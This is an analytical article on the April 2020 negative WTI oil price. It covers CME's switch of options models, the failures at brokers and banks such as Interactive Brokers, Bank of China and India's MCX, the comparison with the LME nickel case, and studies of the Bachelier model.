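By the CFTC's figures, financial and other non-commercial traders held long positions equal to 54.2% of open contracts when the session began. Almost all of these traders had to sell or move their positions to a later month before expiry. Traders closed about 88% of the open positions that day, which is consistent with forced selling but doesn't show how much of it was forced. Zimbidis and Sircar warn that total open contracts cannot show who had to sell.

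This pressure was concentrated in one expiring contract, and that matters for CME's plan. WTI futures for all other delivery months settled above zero on 20 April.

### Did CME follow its own timetable?

The settlements around the crash show which part of the plan applied.

| Trade date | May | June | Position under the WTI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | $18.27 | $25.03 | No threshold reached |
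| 20 April | −$37.63 | $20.43 | Below $8, so CME must switch |
| 21 April | $10.01 | $11.57 | May back inside the band, on its last day |

CME never had a chance to use its discretion before the crash, because the price fell through the whole $3 discretionary band during the afternoon. By the next settlement, it was $45.63 below the threshold for a mandatory switch, so nobody at CME had to argue about whether to change models or which one to use. Clearing firms also benefited from the published rule because they knew what was coming.

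On the most natural reading of its plan, CME switched models one day late. Under the plan, a settlement below $8 would bring in the new model "effective the following trade date", which was 21 April. CME Clearing sent its notice that day but first used the new model in the margin run at the end of trading on 22 April, two trading days after the settlement that triggered the change.

CME had also promised a day's notice, and it gave one. The schedule made it hard to keep both commitments. CME set the price at 2:30 p.m. on Monday, and trading for Tuesday opened at 6 p.m. the same day. If the new model had to apply from the opening, a day's notice was impossible. If it only had to apply to the margin run at the end of Tuesday, CME could have kept both commitments by sending the notice on Monday evening. On a more lenient reading, the "following trade date" is counted from the notice, and CME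 was on time. The plan doesn't specify which reading is correct or which commitment takes priority.

The extra day may have mattered, because June oil fell by $8.86, or 43%, on 21 April. That evening's margin run had to use the old models to value June options at a futures price of $11.57. The earlier example of a $5 put describes this situation, where using a model that doesn't allow prices below zero means the seller posts about a third of the collateral. CME has not published how the delay affected actual margin calls, so the size of any shortfall is unknown.

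A higher threshold could have avoided the problem. The May contract closed below $20 on Friday 17 April. If CME had set its mandatory threshold at $20, it would have had to announce the change by then and could have used the Bachelier model on Monday evening, in the first margin run with a negative settlement. However, many traders would have thought the switch premature, since oil was still some way from zero.

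Checking prices during the day would have helped much less. The May contract was near $4 a little after 1 p.m. and negative about an hour later. An alarm at $8 would have given perhaps two hours' warning, but CME had promised to announce the change a day ahead.

The plan also did not say what to do if the price recovered between the trigger and the switch. On 21 April the May contract settled at $10.01 and expired, so by the evening of the switch no WTI contract had a negative settlement price. The reason for switching had partly gone away, and CME had to judge for itself whether to proceed. It went ahead, which was sensible with June oil at $11.57 after two days of heavy falls.

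The arrangements for negative strikes went as announced. The 23 April issue of CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2020) records that CME listed options with negative strikes on 22 April, for trading the next day. CME then made another fourteen products (thirteen futures and one group of weekly Brent options) eligible for negative prices or strikes from 26 April. For some of these products, CME gave notice of the new options model several days before its trading system accepted negative prices.

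### Products without a trigger of their own

CME also changed the model for options besides those on WTI. The list attached to the CME Clearing notice of 21 April has 17 entries for options: six for WTI, five for Brent, three for heating oil and three for gasoline. The other entries are futures, which need no options model but can be the underlying contract for an option.

The plan set no threshold for Brent. CME may have counted Brent among the "related crude oil options", though a week earlier CME Clearing's list of potentially affected products had put it in a separate category with its own benchmark contract. Brent's price was also much further from zero. The main Brent futures, which trade on the rival exchange ICE, stood at $28.08 on 17 April.

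Gasoline and heating oil had their own thresholds. A settlement price below 30 cents a gallon made the switch optional, and one below 20 cents made it mandatory. CME wrote that it was acting "pursuant to" the plan, but its notice gives no settlement price for either fuel, so it doesn't establish that either threshold was met. If neither fuel had settled below 30 cents, CME went beyond its published rule. Its stated reason for switching all the products on the list was that the new model would accommodate negative futures prices and allow negative strikes.

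There is a practical reason to switch crude and gasoline options together. A trading firm may hold both in the same account and rely on one to offset the other. If the clearing house values them with models that respond differently to a fall in price, part of the offset can disappear for reasons unrelated to the market. But CME did not give this reason, and a firm that read the plan literally could have expected its gasoline options to stay on the old model.

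A month later, CME used the same fallback for natural gas, which the April plan had not mentioned, with no published threshold. CME Clearing's *Valuation Model Change for Four Natural Gas Option Products* (2020) moved four options on European natural gas futures to the Bachelier model. CME issued the notice on Friday 22 May, and it took effect on Tuesday 26 May, with a public holiday in between.

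CME could take more time when it was not responding to a crash. In August, CME Clearing announced the return to the old models eighteen days in advance.

### Which options had a negative price beneath them?

Black 76 fails visibly when the futures price is negative, but this matters only for options that have not expired. On 20 April, the May future was the only WTI contract that settled below zero, and the standard options on it had probably expired the week before. Exercising such an option gives the holder a futures contract, so exchanges normally have the option expire a few days before the future to give the holder time to close the position. All standard options with later expiries were on futures with positive prices.

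According to CME Group's *April Options Review*, which appears to cover April 2020, standard WTI options made up about 64% of the 4.58 million open contracts in crude oil options. Another 18% were options on the price gap between neighbouring WTI months, a type of spread option. Any May–June options of this type still open on 20 April had an extremely negative underlying price, but CME already used the Bachelier model for spread options.

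Average-price options, about 9% of the total, depend on an average over a period, which a single bad day moves only a little. In a month with 21 trading days, a settlement of minus $37.63 instead of $18.27 lowers the average by $2.66. For the average to be negative, the other twenty settlements would have to average less than $1.88, and oil never came close to that in April. Weekly options were less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Some daily or weekly options may have had the May contract as their underlying, but there can't have been many.

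The failure that drew the most attention, a formula that cannot take the logarithm of a negative number, probably affected few or no live options. The silent failure was the larger problem because it affected low-strike puts on June oil and the shocked prices in the margin run. The old models also could not value the negative-strike options that CME was about to list.

June oil was at $11.57 on 21 April, still 57 cents above the top of the discretionary band. If CME had tied its rule to the delivery months that had live options, neither day's settlement would have triggered it. Because the rule covered prices "in any month", the collapse of an expiring contract could serve as a warning for later contracts, but a squeeze confined to one contract could also change the valuation of options running for years.

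### Did the preparations encourage the fall?

The best-known complaint came from Harold Hamm, founder and executive chairman of the oil producer Continental Resources. *Oil exec and Trump ally Hamm seeks US probe of oil price* (Prentice, 2020) reports that on 21 April Hamm asked the CFTC to investigate possible manipulation, failed systems or programming errors. Continental also complained to CME. Bloomberg Law's *Oilman Hamm Demands Price-Crash Probe, Suspects Manipulation* (2020) quotes the company as suspecting "market manipulation or a flawed new computer model". Continental had a strong interest in the matter because it had not hedged its production against falling prices.

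Hamm's letter, summarised in OK Energy Today's *Hamm thinks Chicago Mercantile Exchange contributed to negative oil prices* (2020), linked CME's announcements to the crash. It cited the plan of 8 April and the message of 20 April that WTI could trade below zero. Hamm said that after the 20 April message, the May contract plunged to about $4 and trading became more active. Most of the fall came in the last 22 minutes.

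CME called the allegations "factually inaccurate" and attributed the price to weak demand, oversupply and full storage. CFTC chairman Heath Tarbert also pointed to supply and demand.

Hamm's suspicion about a new computer model is wrong if he meant the Bachelier model, which CME adopted for WTI options only after the crash and does not use to price futures. MarketWatch also confused the options model with futures pricing. On the day of the crash, its story about futures, *Oil can trade negative on the CME's exchange*, described the plan as a switch to a price model "that would allow for negative pricing".

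CME's decision to accept orders below zero is a more serious matter. If the trading system had still rejected them, nobody could have sold a May future for less than a cent. Sellers would have queued at that price, and those who found no buyer would have faced delivery. The settlement price might still have been negative, because the exchange calculated it from the June price and the gap between the two months. Traders could already quote that gap at any negative value, subject to the usual price controls, if they found someone to trade with. With June at $20.43, a May price more than $20.43 lower would be below zero.

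It is harder to judge whether the announcements themselves pushed the price down. Traders learned from them that the exchange considered negative prices possible, and those who had assumed a floor at zero may have stopped bidding or sold sooner. OptionMetrics makes a similar argument, saying that the command center's message further encouraged traders who wanted to squeeze the remaining holders, and that many of those holders probably never saw the message. CME's website still showed a minimum price of one cent at the time.

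The two accounts differ, however, on the order of events. Hamm placed the message in the morning, before the price fell to $4. OptionMetrics places it a little after 1 p.m., when the price had already fallen that far. If OptionMetrics is right, the contract had lost almost $14 since the opening before CME sent the message, and it lost another $44 before reaching its low. One would expect a sharp fall after the announcement if the announcement mattered, but also if a shortage of buyers was rapidly getting worse as the close approached.

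The plan of 8 April applied equally to every WTI contract, and all of them except May settled above zero on 20 April. Publishing the plan was therefore not enough to drive a contract negative. This rough comparison cannot rule out an effect from the command center's message, because the message named only contracts for May.

CFTC staff had the transaction records needed to study the minutes before and after the message, but they mention it in a footnote and do not examine its effect. They also state that their report does not address whether any trading was manipulative. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that CME removed an obstacle to negative prices and may have sped up a fall that storage, expiry and forced selling had already started.

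Keeping the plan secret would also have caused problems, because firms needed the notices to adapt their software. Even with the notices, some brokers' systems failed on 20 April. Without them, firms would have learned on the evening of 21 April that a different model would set their margin the next day. CME's final step is harder to defend. It opened the live market to negative prices and then sent a message about it while prices were falling. An announcement a few days earlier would have given traders the same information while they still had time to act on it.

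### ICE and the Brent options

ICE, whose European exchange lists Brent futures, also prepared for negative prices, but its public rule was looser than CME's. In the week of the crash, it announced that it would soon list options with negative strikes. Bloomberg quotes its warning that if prices dropped "precipitously" and came close to zero, it would bring the change forward during the trading session. CME, by contrast, had promised a day's notice. ICE's statement gave no figure for "close to zero", so firms had to guess when it would act.

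Accounts of ICE's options model differ. A Reuters report of 29 April, carried by BOE Report (2020), describes ICE as ready to change from Black 76 to the Bachelier model "if needed". About six weeks after the crash, *A positive response to negative oil prices* reported that both CME and ICE had decided in April to switch immediately. Both accounts could be true if ICE first said it was ready and then decided at the end of the month, but neither source gives a date for the change or mentions a published price threshold like CME's.

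## Which firms and exchanges were not ready, and what did it cost?

CME's switch changed how its clearing house valued options, but it could not change the software of the brokers, banks and foreign exchanges that took their prices from New York. Several still used systems built on the assumption that oil prices could not fall below zero, and on 20 April 2020 some of their customers lost more than they had thought possible. These losses came from futures and products linked to futures, so no options model was involved. But the firms had built the same assumption as Black 76 into their price filters, order forms, margin rules and customer contracts.

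### Interactive Brokers

The best-documented case is the US online broker Interactive Brokers. The account comes from the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settlement order the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Interactive Brokers did not let customers hold the main WTI contract close to expiry, when a holder may have to take delivery of oil, so none of them held it that day. Instead they held two contracts that pay out in cash, a smaller "E-mini" future on NYMEX and a WTI future on ICE's European exchange. Both took their final price from the main contract, so they still settled at minus $37.63.

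Interactive Brokers knew that negative prices were possible, because CME had published three notices about them in April. Its programmers were changing the code and had begun testing. CME's test environment was of limited help, because CME Clearing had not opened it for the E-mini, and the ICE contract belonged to a different exchange. When the price went below zero, Interactive Brokers had not yet changed the setting that would make its oil futures "negative-capable". The consequences spread through its systems:

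1. A system called Ticker Farm supplied live prices to customers' screens and to the firm's internal systems. It treated the negative prices as errors and rejected them.
2. The screens therefore did not show customers the negative prices properly.
3. Customers could not enter orders with a negative price limit, or orders to close their long positions once the price was below zero. Some buy orders did go through at negative prices.
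4. The credit system, which values customers' accounts, received no negative prices either. It overstated the value of accounts with long positions, so the firm's automatic liquidation did not sell positions in accounts that had run out of margin.

A filter like this is useful because price feeds contain mistakes, and one false price can set off forced sales. But this filter's definition of an impossible price reflected 37 years in which WTI futures had always traded above zero, so on 20 April it discarded correct data. The safeguards that should have limited the damage depended on the same feed, so they failed at the same time.

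Although a single negative price is probably a misprint, negative prices that continue for twenty minutes in two contracts on two exchanges are probably real. The firm could have told the difference by comparing the rejected prices with those of the main WTI contract, or by having the filter alert staff after several rejections in a row.

The firm also found that its margin system had gone wrong while prices were still positive. A customer normally needed $8,462.50 in spare funds to open a long position in the ICE contract, but the system capped this requirement at the full value of the contract. The cap makes sense if the price can't go below zero, because a buyer then can't lose more than the contract is worth.

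At $2 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels was worth $2,000, so a customer with enough money for one contract under the normal rule could buy four. Each contract lost $39,630 by the settlement. The CFTC found that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the firm's usual requirement allowed. The required margin fell as the price approached zero, just when buyers needed more. The firm discovered this only when it reviewed its trade records afterward.

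Interactive Brokers paid more than $82.57 million to 272 customers, or about $300,000 each on average. It compensated those who had held their positions until settlement and had been logged in at any time between 2:08 and 2:30 p.m., while the price was negative. The payments covered the difference between zero and the actual settlement price, or $37,630 per 1,000 barrels, so customers still bore their losses down to zero.

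The CFTC ordered restitution of $82.57 million, which the firm had already paid, and a penalty of $1.75 million. It reduced the penalty because the firm had cooperated and repaired its systems. The restitution probably overstates the harm the software caused. Some customers would have kept their positions, hoping for a recovery, even if they had seen the price, and those who tried to sell would have found few buyers.

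The CFTC based its case on a rule that requires brokers to supervise their business diligently, so it did not have to prove fraud or any other violation. Interactive Brokers had received the warning and started work but had not finished in time.

CFTC commissioner Stump (2021), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Settlement with Interactive Brokers*, agreed that the firm had broken this rule but disagreed with part of the reasoning on the penalty. Firms can earn a reduction by reporting their own misconduct promptly and before it is about to become public. Interactive Brokers reported its problems on 21 April. Stump accepted that this was too late to count as voluntary, since the press had already covered the story widely and the firm had issued a press release, but she objected to the view that the report had not been prompt. She thought it would be unreasonable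 for the CFTC to expect the firm to report its unfinished upgrade before 20 April, because oil futures had never traded below zero and the firm was already working on the problem.

Stump's objection is reasonable as a matter of enforcement, but it does not address the fact that nobody outside Interactive Brokers had to know the firm could not yet handle negative prices. CME Clearing's notice of 15 April offered tests to firms "wishing" to run them and did not ask for the results. Requiring each firm to confirm that it was ready would at least have shown CME where the problems were before the market opened on 20 April.

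### Customers who sued their brokers

Customers of other brokers described similar faults but had less success in court. In *Wang v. Ameritrade et al*, Judge Kendall (2020) dismissed the claims of John Lindstrom, a private investor who lost $66,390 on three oil contracts at TD Ameritrade. Lindstrom had received a margin call of $8,402.50 that morning and paid in $30,000, expecting this to be more than enough. According to the complaint, the broker's system would have rejected any order at a negative price with a message that the limit had to be positive.

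Judge Kendall considered this the strongest part of the case, because the broker allegedly knew what was coming and did nothing to prepare. But Lindstrom had never tried to place such an order, so he could not show that the fault had harmed him. The judge also found that the broker had no duty to pass on CME's notices, which anyone could read. The 8 April notice had invited firms to "do their own planning" for negative prices.

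A suit against another broker, AMP Global Clearing, also failed. Bloomberg Law's *Negative Oil Price Case Against Online Brokerage Hits Setback* (2021) reports that traders complained that AMP's platform did not recognise trades at negative prices, but that the judge saw no plausible reason for the company to defraud them. Fraud claims are a poor fit for this kind of failure because a broker with outdated software may have to cover its customers' losses itself. The supervision rule was easier to apply to Interactive Brokers because it doesn't depend on motive.

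The Ameritrade case also provides evidence on when CME sent its warning of 20 April, which Harold Hamm and OptionMetrics disagree about. Lindstrom's complaint puts the warning at 10:50 a.m. in Chicago, which was 11:50 in New York. The complaint seems to mix up the two time zones elsewhere, so the correct time may be 10:50 in New York. Either time supports Hamm's claim that the warning came before the fall to $4. Both times are also before the decline sped up around noon, which makes an effect on the price somewhat more plausible. However, the time is an allegation that the court accepted only to decide whether to dismiss the case.

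### Bank of China's retail product

The largest reported losses were in China, among people who had never opened a futures account. *原油宝穿仓，谁来买单？* (张, 刘 and 王, 2021), a teaching case from Peking University, describes Bank of China's Yuanyou Bao product. The bank launched it in January 2018 and advertised it as suitable for beginners without financial knowledge. Customers could start with a single barrel, and they traded on the bank's own platform at prices linked to WTI futures. The bank matched buyers with sellers and hedged any imbalance with futures at CME.

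Customers had to deposit the full value of their position, while the bank needed only about 13.4% for its own trades at CME. The full deposit made the product look safe, because a customer who pays the whole price of a barrel can't end up in debt unless the price falls below zero. The bank used a risk questionnaire to ask customers what share of their money they were willing to lose, from 10% to 100%, but the questionnaire did not mention that they might owe the bank money.

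Argus Media's *Bank of China fined for losses after negative WTI price* (2020) reports that the bank's system was also supposed to close a position automatically when its margin fell below 20%. For someone who had bought at $20 a barrel, that point would come at $4. The May contract reached that price a little after 1 a.m. Chinese time and was below zero about an hour later. The mechanism did not work, and the bank settled the product at minus $37.63. This customer would have lost the original $20 a barrel and owed another $37.63, almost twice the original investment. 张 and colleagues put the average debt at roughly two to three times the original investment.

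*Banking regulator opens investigation into paper crude* (Guo, 2020) reports that about 60,000 investors lost some 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion). The bank agreed to take on part of the losses and to return 20% of the original investment to customers who had put in less than 10 million yuan. A court in Nanjing later ordered the bank to repay 20% and bear all other losses on the product (Khan, 2021). So these customers lost most of what they had invested but no longer owed the bank anything.

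In December 2020 the Chinese banking regulator fined Bank of China 50.5 million yuan, about half a percent of the reported losses. Caixin's *Bank of China Fined $7.7 Million After Crude Futures Carnage* (2020) reports that the fine was partly for failing to stress-test the product, manage its risks or tell investors enough about it. Even a stress test at a price of minus $1 would have raised the question of who pays for losses beyond a customer's deposit.

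Other Chinese banks sold similar products and avoided the crash. Argus Media reports that the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Construction Bank and Minsheng Bank rolled their products over five days before the settlement date. Their customers no longer held the expiring contract, so the banks didn't need software that could handle negative prices. Interactive Brokers later took a similar precaution by stopping customers from opening new positions in cash-settled futures during the last five trading days. Exiting a contract early is an easy fallback for a firm that can't upgrade in time, as long as there are still plenty of buyers.

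### India's MCX exchange

India's Multi Commodity Exchange (MCX) handled about 95% of the country's trading in crude oil futures. Its contract paid out in cash, using the NYMEX settlement price converted into rupees. But MCX "did not have the ability to account for negative prices on its platform", according to Argus Media's *Negative crude prices roil investors in India, China* (2020). Business Standard's *Why brokers are up in arms against MCX over the April crude* reports that some brokers had assured buyers the price could not go below zero.

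India's pandemic lockdown had made matters worse, because from 30 March MCX closed at 5 p.m. instead of 11:30 p.m. The new closing time was 7:30 a.m. in New York, seven hours before NYMEX set the price at which the Indian contract would expire. On 1 April, an association of brokers had asked for the normal hours back, warning that the early close could expose traders to sudden price gaps.

On the evening of 20 April, MCX published a provisional settlement price of one rupee a barrel. Early the next morning it replaced this with minus 2,884 rupees (minus $37.63). One trading firm, Dhanera Diamonds, held 2,965 contracts of 100 barrels each. It had spent about 608 million rupees on them and now owed another 855 million (about $11 million).

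Estimates of the total loss to holders of long positions range from 4.18 billion rupees (roughly $55 million) in Business Today's *WTI crude oil price drop effect* (2020) to about 5 billion rupees (roughly $65 million) in *When Crude Oil Price Went Below Zero at Mcx Ltd*, a business-school case by Basu, Rajib and Arora. Brokers had to pay the exchange, then try to recover the money from their clients. The broker Zerodha estimated in *Policy change for trading in cash-settled commodities* (2020) that clients across the industry might default on more than 3 billion rupees.

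MCX had tried to protect itself by raising margin from 10–15% of the contract's value before the crisis to 65% from 3 March and 100% in April. Three days after the crash, the finance scholar Varma explained in *WTI crude futures in India* why even 100% was too little. If the price can become negative, a buyer can lose more than the whole value of the contract. A margin set as a percentage of the price also shrinks as the price falls, the same flaw as the cap at Interactive Brokers. Varma thought MCX should have suspended the May contract in early or mid-April and settled it at that day's price. By then, he argued, the contract mostly reflected whether storage space was left at Cushing, so it was no longer useful to Indian firms that wanted protection against energy prices.

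In June 2026 the Bombay High Court rejected the traders' challenge and upheld the negative settlement in *Dhanera Diamonds & Others Versus Securities & Exchange Board of India* (Chagla, 2026). The contract was to settle at the NYMEX settlement price, whatever it was, and the one-rupee price had only been provisional. Keeping the one-rupee price would have taken money from the traders on the other side, who had been right about the market. The court also pointed to CME's public warnings and found that the traders had chosen to keep their positions.

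The judgment is less convincing on the trading hours. The court reasoned that the early close made no difference because the price went negative only after 11:30 p.m. But the May contract was still near $4 a little after 10:30 p.m. in Mumbai, so with normal hours, traders could have watched the price fall that evening and sold while it was still positive. The court's better argument is that they could also have sold before 5 p.m.

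In September 2020, five months after the crash, India's market regulator, SEBI, issued a fallback that includes the return condition CME's plan lacked. *Alternate Risk Management Framework Applicable in case of Near Zero and Negative* (2020) requires clearing houses that handle vulnerable commodities to prepare a second method for calculating margin. The method assumes that price changes are normally distributed in absolute terms, values options with the Bachelier model or a similar one, and sets a minimum margin in rupees so the requirement can't fall to zero.

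SEBI lists several warning signs that should prompt a clearing house to review whether to switch, including a fall of more than 50% within 20 trading days and a price no higher than the past year's largest move over the time needed to close a position. A clearing house should also hold a review when the foreign exchange behind a benchmark price prepares for negative prices. Under that rule, CME's plan of 8 April would have led to a review at MCX twelve days before the crash.

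The clearing house can return to the normal method only after the conditions that caused the switch have passed and the two methods produce similar margins. If it uses price thresholds, the threshold for returning must be well above the one for switching, so that it doesn't keep changing methods.

### The London Metal Exchange and nickel

Whatever the faults of its plan, CME had told firms what it would do. The London Metal Exchange (LME) had no comparable published plan when the price of nickel soared in March 2022, and it made its main decisions during and after the surge.

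Zimbidis and Sircar describe the nickel crisis as the mirror image of the oil crash, since sellers who could not deliver nickel had to buy, whereas buyers who could not take delivery of oil had to sell. The LME accepts only high-grade refined nickel, known as Class I, but much of the world's production is lower grade. A producer that had sold LME futures to hedge against falling prices therefore could not always deliver its own metal. Stocks available in LME warehouses had fallen from 173,000 tonnes in September 2021 to about 80,000 by 24 February 2022, when Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine.

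As the price rose, firms that had sold futures had to post more margin. Some bought futures to reduce their positions, which pushed the price up further. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, in a 2023 review for the LME, identified large short positions and rising margin requirements among the causes. On 8 March the price reached $101,365 a tonne. The LME suspended trading and later cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion.

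The LME argued that the market had become disorderly and that prices no longer reflected the value of physical nickel. If the trades had stood, its clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion more in margin, and the exchange feared that several members would default. Its critics included the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, which had sold nickel at the high prices and lost their profits when the LME cancelled the trades. They objected that the exchange had rescued one side of the market at the expense of the other, without hearing from those who would lose.

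Norton Rose Fulbright's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court battle over US$12 billion cancelled nickel* (2024) explains that the High Court in London sided with the exchange, judging its decision in light of the powers in the LME's rules. The Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. Although the LME had the legal power to cancel the nickel trades, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £9.2 million in March 2025 because its systems and controls had not been adequate for severe market stress.

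The nickel case is only partly comparable to CME's change of options model. Black 76 can value options with nickel at $101,365 a tonne as easily as at $20,000, so the LME did not need a different formula. Its problem was a squeeze, in which traders had to buy at almost any price, and the margin calls that followed. The LME also reversed trades that firms had already made, whereas CME let the trades at negative prices stand and changed how it would value options from then on.

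MCX is the more useful comparison. Judges left the decision to the exchange both when Indian traders tried to undo a settlement at an extreme price and when traders in London tried to restore trades at extreme prices. A firm therefore can't rely on the courts to know in advance whether a trade at an extreme price will stand, and has to check the exchange's rules. MCX's contract was fairly clear because it named the price that would apply, whereas traders on the LME on 8 March had to guess how the exchange would use its general powers.

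## Did the Bachelier model work better, and why did CME switch back?

The Bachelier model fitted the market prices of oil options in 2020 more closely than Black 76 did. No published study appears to have tested whether it also produced better margin calls. CME returned to Black 76 and the Whaley model on 31 August 2020 and gave no reason. By then oil cost a little over $40 a barrel, a price at which the old models work well.

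### A flatter smile

A model with a flatter volatility smile needs less correction to match market prices at each strike. Galeeva and Ronn compared the two models on this basis in *Oil futures volatility smiles in 2020*. They calculated implied volatilities under both models using option prices from all of 2020, for contracts from the nearest delivery month to the twelfth. The Bachelier smile was significantly flatter in the crash conditions that followed mid-February.

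A clearing house has to estimate a volatility for every option that did not trade, and a flat smile makes this easier. In the earlier example of $10 oil with three months to expiry, suppose market prices follow the Bachelier model exactly, with a volatility of $15 a year. Only the $10 and $5 puts trade, and the clearing house needs a value for the $2.50 put.

Under the Bachelier model, both traded puts have a volatility of $15. Using that figure for the third put gives the correct value, 62 cents. Under Black 76, the traded puts have volatilities of 154% and 218%. If the clearing house extends the line through those two points, it gets a volatility of 250% and a value of 37 cents. If it reuses 218%, it gets 24 cents. The correct volatility is 304%, which the clearing house has no way of knowing. Real prices did not follow the Bachelier model exactly, so the advantage in practice was smaller.

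Galeeva and Ronn attribute the flatter smile to the relationship between the two implied volatilities. The Bachelier volatility is approximately the Black volatility multiplied by a kind of average of the futures price and the strike. This average falls as the strike falls. In 2020 the Black volatility rose steeply towards low strikes, and the falling average cancelled much of that rise.

In a calmer market, the same arithmetic favors the Black model. If oil costs $60 and the Black smile is flat at 34%, the Bachelier volatility rises from about $15 a year at a strike of $30 to about $25 at a strike of $90. The flatter Bachelier smile in 2020 therefore doesn't show that the model has a general advantage.

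Galeeva and Ronn also found that the relationship holds over a wide range of expiries and volatilities, but not for extreme strikes or high Black volatilities. In the example above, the approximation gives 208% for the $5 put and 277% for the $2.50 put, compared with exact figures of 218% and 304%. CME faced both low strikes and high volatility in April 2020, so the explanation is weakest under the conditions in which CME most needed a new model.

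Some of the prices in their data also contradicted each other. For instance, a trader who buys one call with a $20 strike and one with a $22 strike, and sells two with a $21 strike, can't lose money at expiry, so nobody should be paid to take this position. Yet at the quoted prices, a trader would sometimes have been paid about two cents to take it. The third-nearest contract had the most contradictions, about 30 a day between March and July 2020, and the twelfth had none. Galeeva and Ronn changed the quotes by the smallest amounts that removed the contradictions. The contradictions were too small to have produced the flatter smile, but they suggest that some quotes were out of date.

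### The options market from April to August

Baviera and Massaria studied the whole period in which CME used the Bachelier model for WTI options. They collected daily prices for 91 trading days from 23 April to 31 August 2020, covering 314 strikes and nine expiries, the last in December 2022. The lowest strike in their data is $2.50, so their results don't cover the options with negative strikes, which were one of CME's two stated reasons for the switch.

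They fitted their extended Bachelier model in three stages:

1. They worked out the futures prices and interest rates implied by the option prices.
2. For each expiry, they set the volatility so that the model matched the option whose strike equals the futures price.
3. They chose one value for the tilt of the smile and one for its curvature, shared by all expiries, to fit the remaining options within $30 of the futures price.

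Baviera and Massaria built the model to match the market exactly in the first two stages, so the pricing errors measure only how well the last two numbers reproduce the rest of the smile. For 29 April, one of the most volatile periods, they compared the model with three others. They left out the nearest expiry, so each model had to fit eight expiries.

| Model | Parameters | Pricing error |
|---|---|---|
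| Slice-by-slice | Three for each expiry | The smallest |
| Additive Bachelier (their own) | One for each expiry, plus two shared | Close to the smallest up to about a year, then larger |
| Lévy Bachelier | Three shared by all expiries | Almost ten times the smallest |
| Additive logistic | A different distribution of price moves | Almost ten times the smallest |

Their model needs ten numbers, while the slice-by-slice version needs 24 and may give contradictory prices for different expiries.

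The shape of the smile was also stable. When Baviera and Massaria reused the previous day's tilt and curvature, the typical pricing error grew by about a cent or less on almost every date. Week-old values also added about a cent or less, except on 27 May, when they added just under 2.5 cents. This test is easier than it sounds because the model still received each day's new futures prices and volatilities.

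The benchmarks include neither Black 76 nor the plain Bachelier model, so the comparison can't show which of CME's two models did better. But the extended model's fitted curvature shows how far the plain Bachelier model, which has a curvature of zero, was from describing the market. The fitted curvature stayed close to 1 until mid-July, then settled at about 0.5 until the end of August. If the smile has no tilt, a curvature of 1 gives a kurtosis (a standard measure of how likely extreme moves are) of 6 and a curvature of 0.5 gives 4.5, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Even in August, option prices implied far more risk of extreme moves than a bell curve allows.

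This matters most at strikes far below the futures price. The next table, again for $10 oil and three months to expiry, compares the plain model with the simplest version of the extended one, which has a curvature of 1 and no tilt. Both models give the $10 put the same value.

| Strike of the put | Plain Bachelier | With a curvature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.99 | $2.99 |
| $5 | $1.13 | $1.30 |
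| $0 | $0.32 | $0.56 |
| −$10 | $0.01 | $0.11 |

With a single volatility for all strikes, the plain Bachelier model undervalues the put with a strike of minus $10 by a factor of about twelve. Used this way, it was least reliable for the negative strikes that CME had adopted it to support.

Baviera and Massaria describe the market in these months as relatively illiquid. Their data included an average of 148 strikes with both a call and a put for the June 2020 expiry, about 100 each for September and December, four for September 2021 and three for June 2022. For the later expiries, the clearing house probably had to rely on its model for most strikes.

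They see another sign of distress in the interest rates implied by option prices. These rates can be calculated because the gap between a call and a put with the same strike and expiry depends on the futures price, the strike and the interest rate. For the later expiries, the implied rate differed from the market rate by about 0.02 percentage points on average. For the nearest expiry, the difference grew to several percentage points as the last day approached.

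Small pricing errors may explain part of that difference. A week before expiry, an error of half a cent across a $50 range of strikes shifts the implied annual interest rate by about half a percentage point. The small number of usable strikes is therefore better evidence of illiquidity than the implied rates are.

### What the later review offered

Firms that had to adopt the Bachelier model in April 2020 had little reference material. Choi and colleagues found that the academic work was scattered across papers, many of them unpublished. They note that the Wikipedia article on the model was created on 21 April 2020, the day CME gave notice of the switch, and that it still lacked the option pricing formula in January 2022.

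They wrote their review to help practitioners who were considering a switch or wanted to run the Bachelier model alongside the standard one. Its most practical result is an improved formula for converting a Black volatility at any strike into a Bachelier volatility. They tested it at a volatility of 200% and found it very close to the exact values. In the example above, it converts the Black volatilities of 218% and 304% to within four cents of the original $15. A trading desk could use a formula like this in a spreadsheet to convert its volatilities for every positive strike overnight.

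Choi and colleagues conclude that Black 76 and the Bachelier model are two points on a continuous range, and they expected the Bachelier model to spread to more products. They take CME's decision as their starting point and don't examine how CME chose its thresholds or timing. Their margin comparison covers bought and sold calls and puts at a range of strikes, but it uses hypothetical one-year options and assumed shocks, so it can't show what clearing members paid in 2020.

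A direct test would calculate margin on members' real portfolios under both models for each of the 91 days and count how often the next day's loss exceeded the margin. In the first weeks, oil was cheap enough for the most extreme SPAN scenarios to produce prices below zero, which the old models can't handle, so the test would need a rule for those cases. CME has the data to run this test but has published no results.

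### Products that changed model in May

The set of options using the Bachelier model changed between April and August. CME's two lists each contain 17 option entries, but not the same 17.

| Date in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 April | 17 entries for oil and fuel options move to the Bachelier model |
| 18 May | Four average-price options move to the Curran model |
| 26 May | Four European gas options move to the Bachelier model |
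| 31 August | 17 entries return to Whaley or Black 76 |

CME Clearing's August list omits four average-price options that were on the April list, one each for WTI, Brent, gasoline and heating oil, probably because they had moved to the Curran model. On 15 May, CME Clearing announced in *Valuation Model Change for Four Average-Price Options* (2020) that it would value four such options with that model from the end of trading on 18 May. The summary on CME's website does not name them, but the number and type match.

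The name usually refers to a method Michael Curran published in 1994 for pricing options on an average price. Like Black 76, it assumes that prices move by percentages and stay above zero. If CME used it in that form, these four options returned to a model that requires positive prices after less than four weeks, fifteen weeks before the rest.

Mathematical convenience can't have been the reason. An average of normally distributed prices is itself normally distributed, so the Bachelier model values these options exactly, while models with percentage moves need an approximation. But an average is less likely to fall below zero than a single price, so a model that allows negative prices was less necessary for them. If the averaging period starts today, the standard deviation of the average is only 58% of that of the final price.

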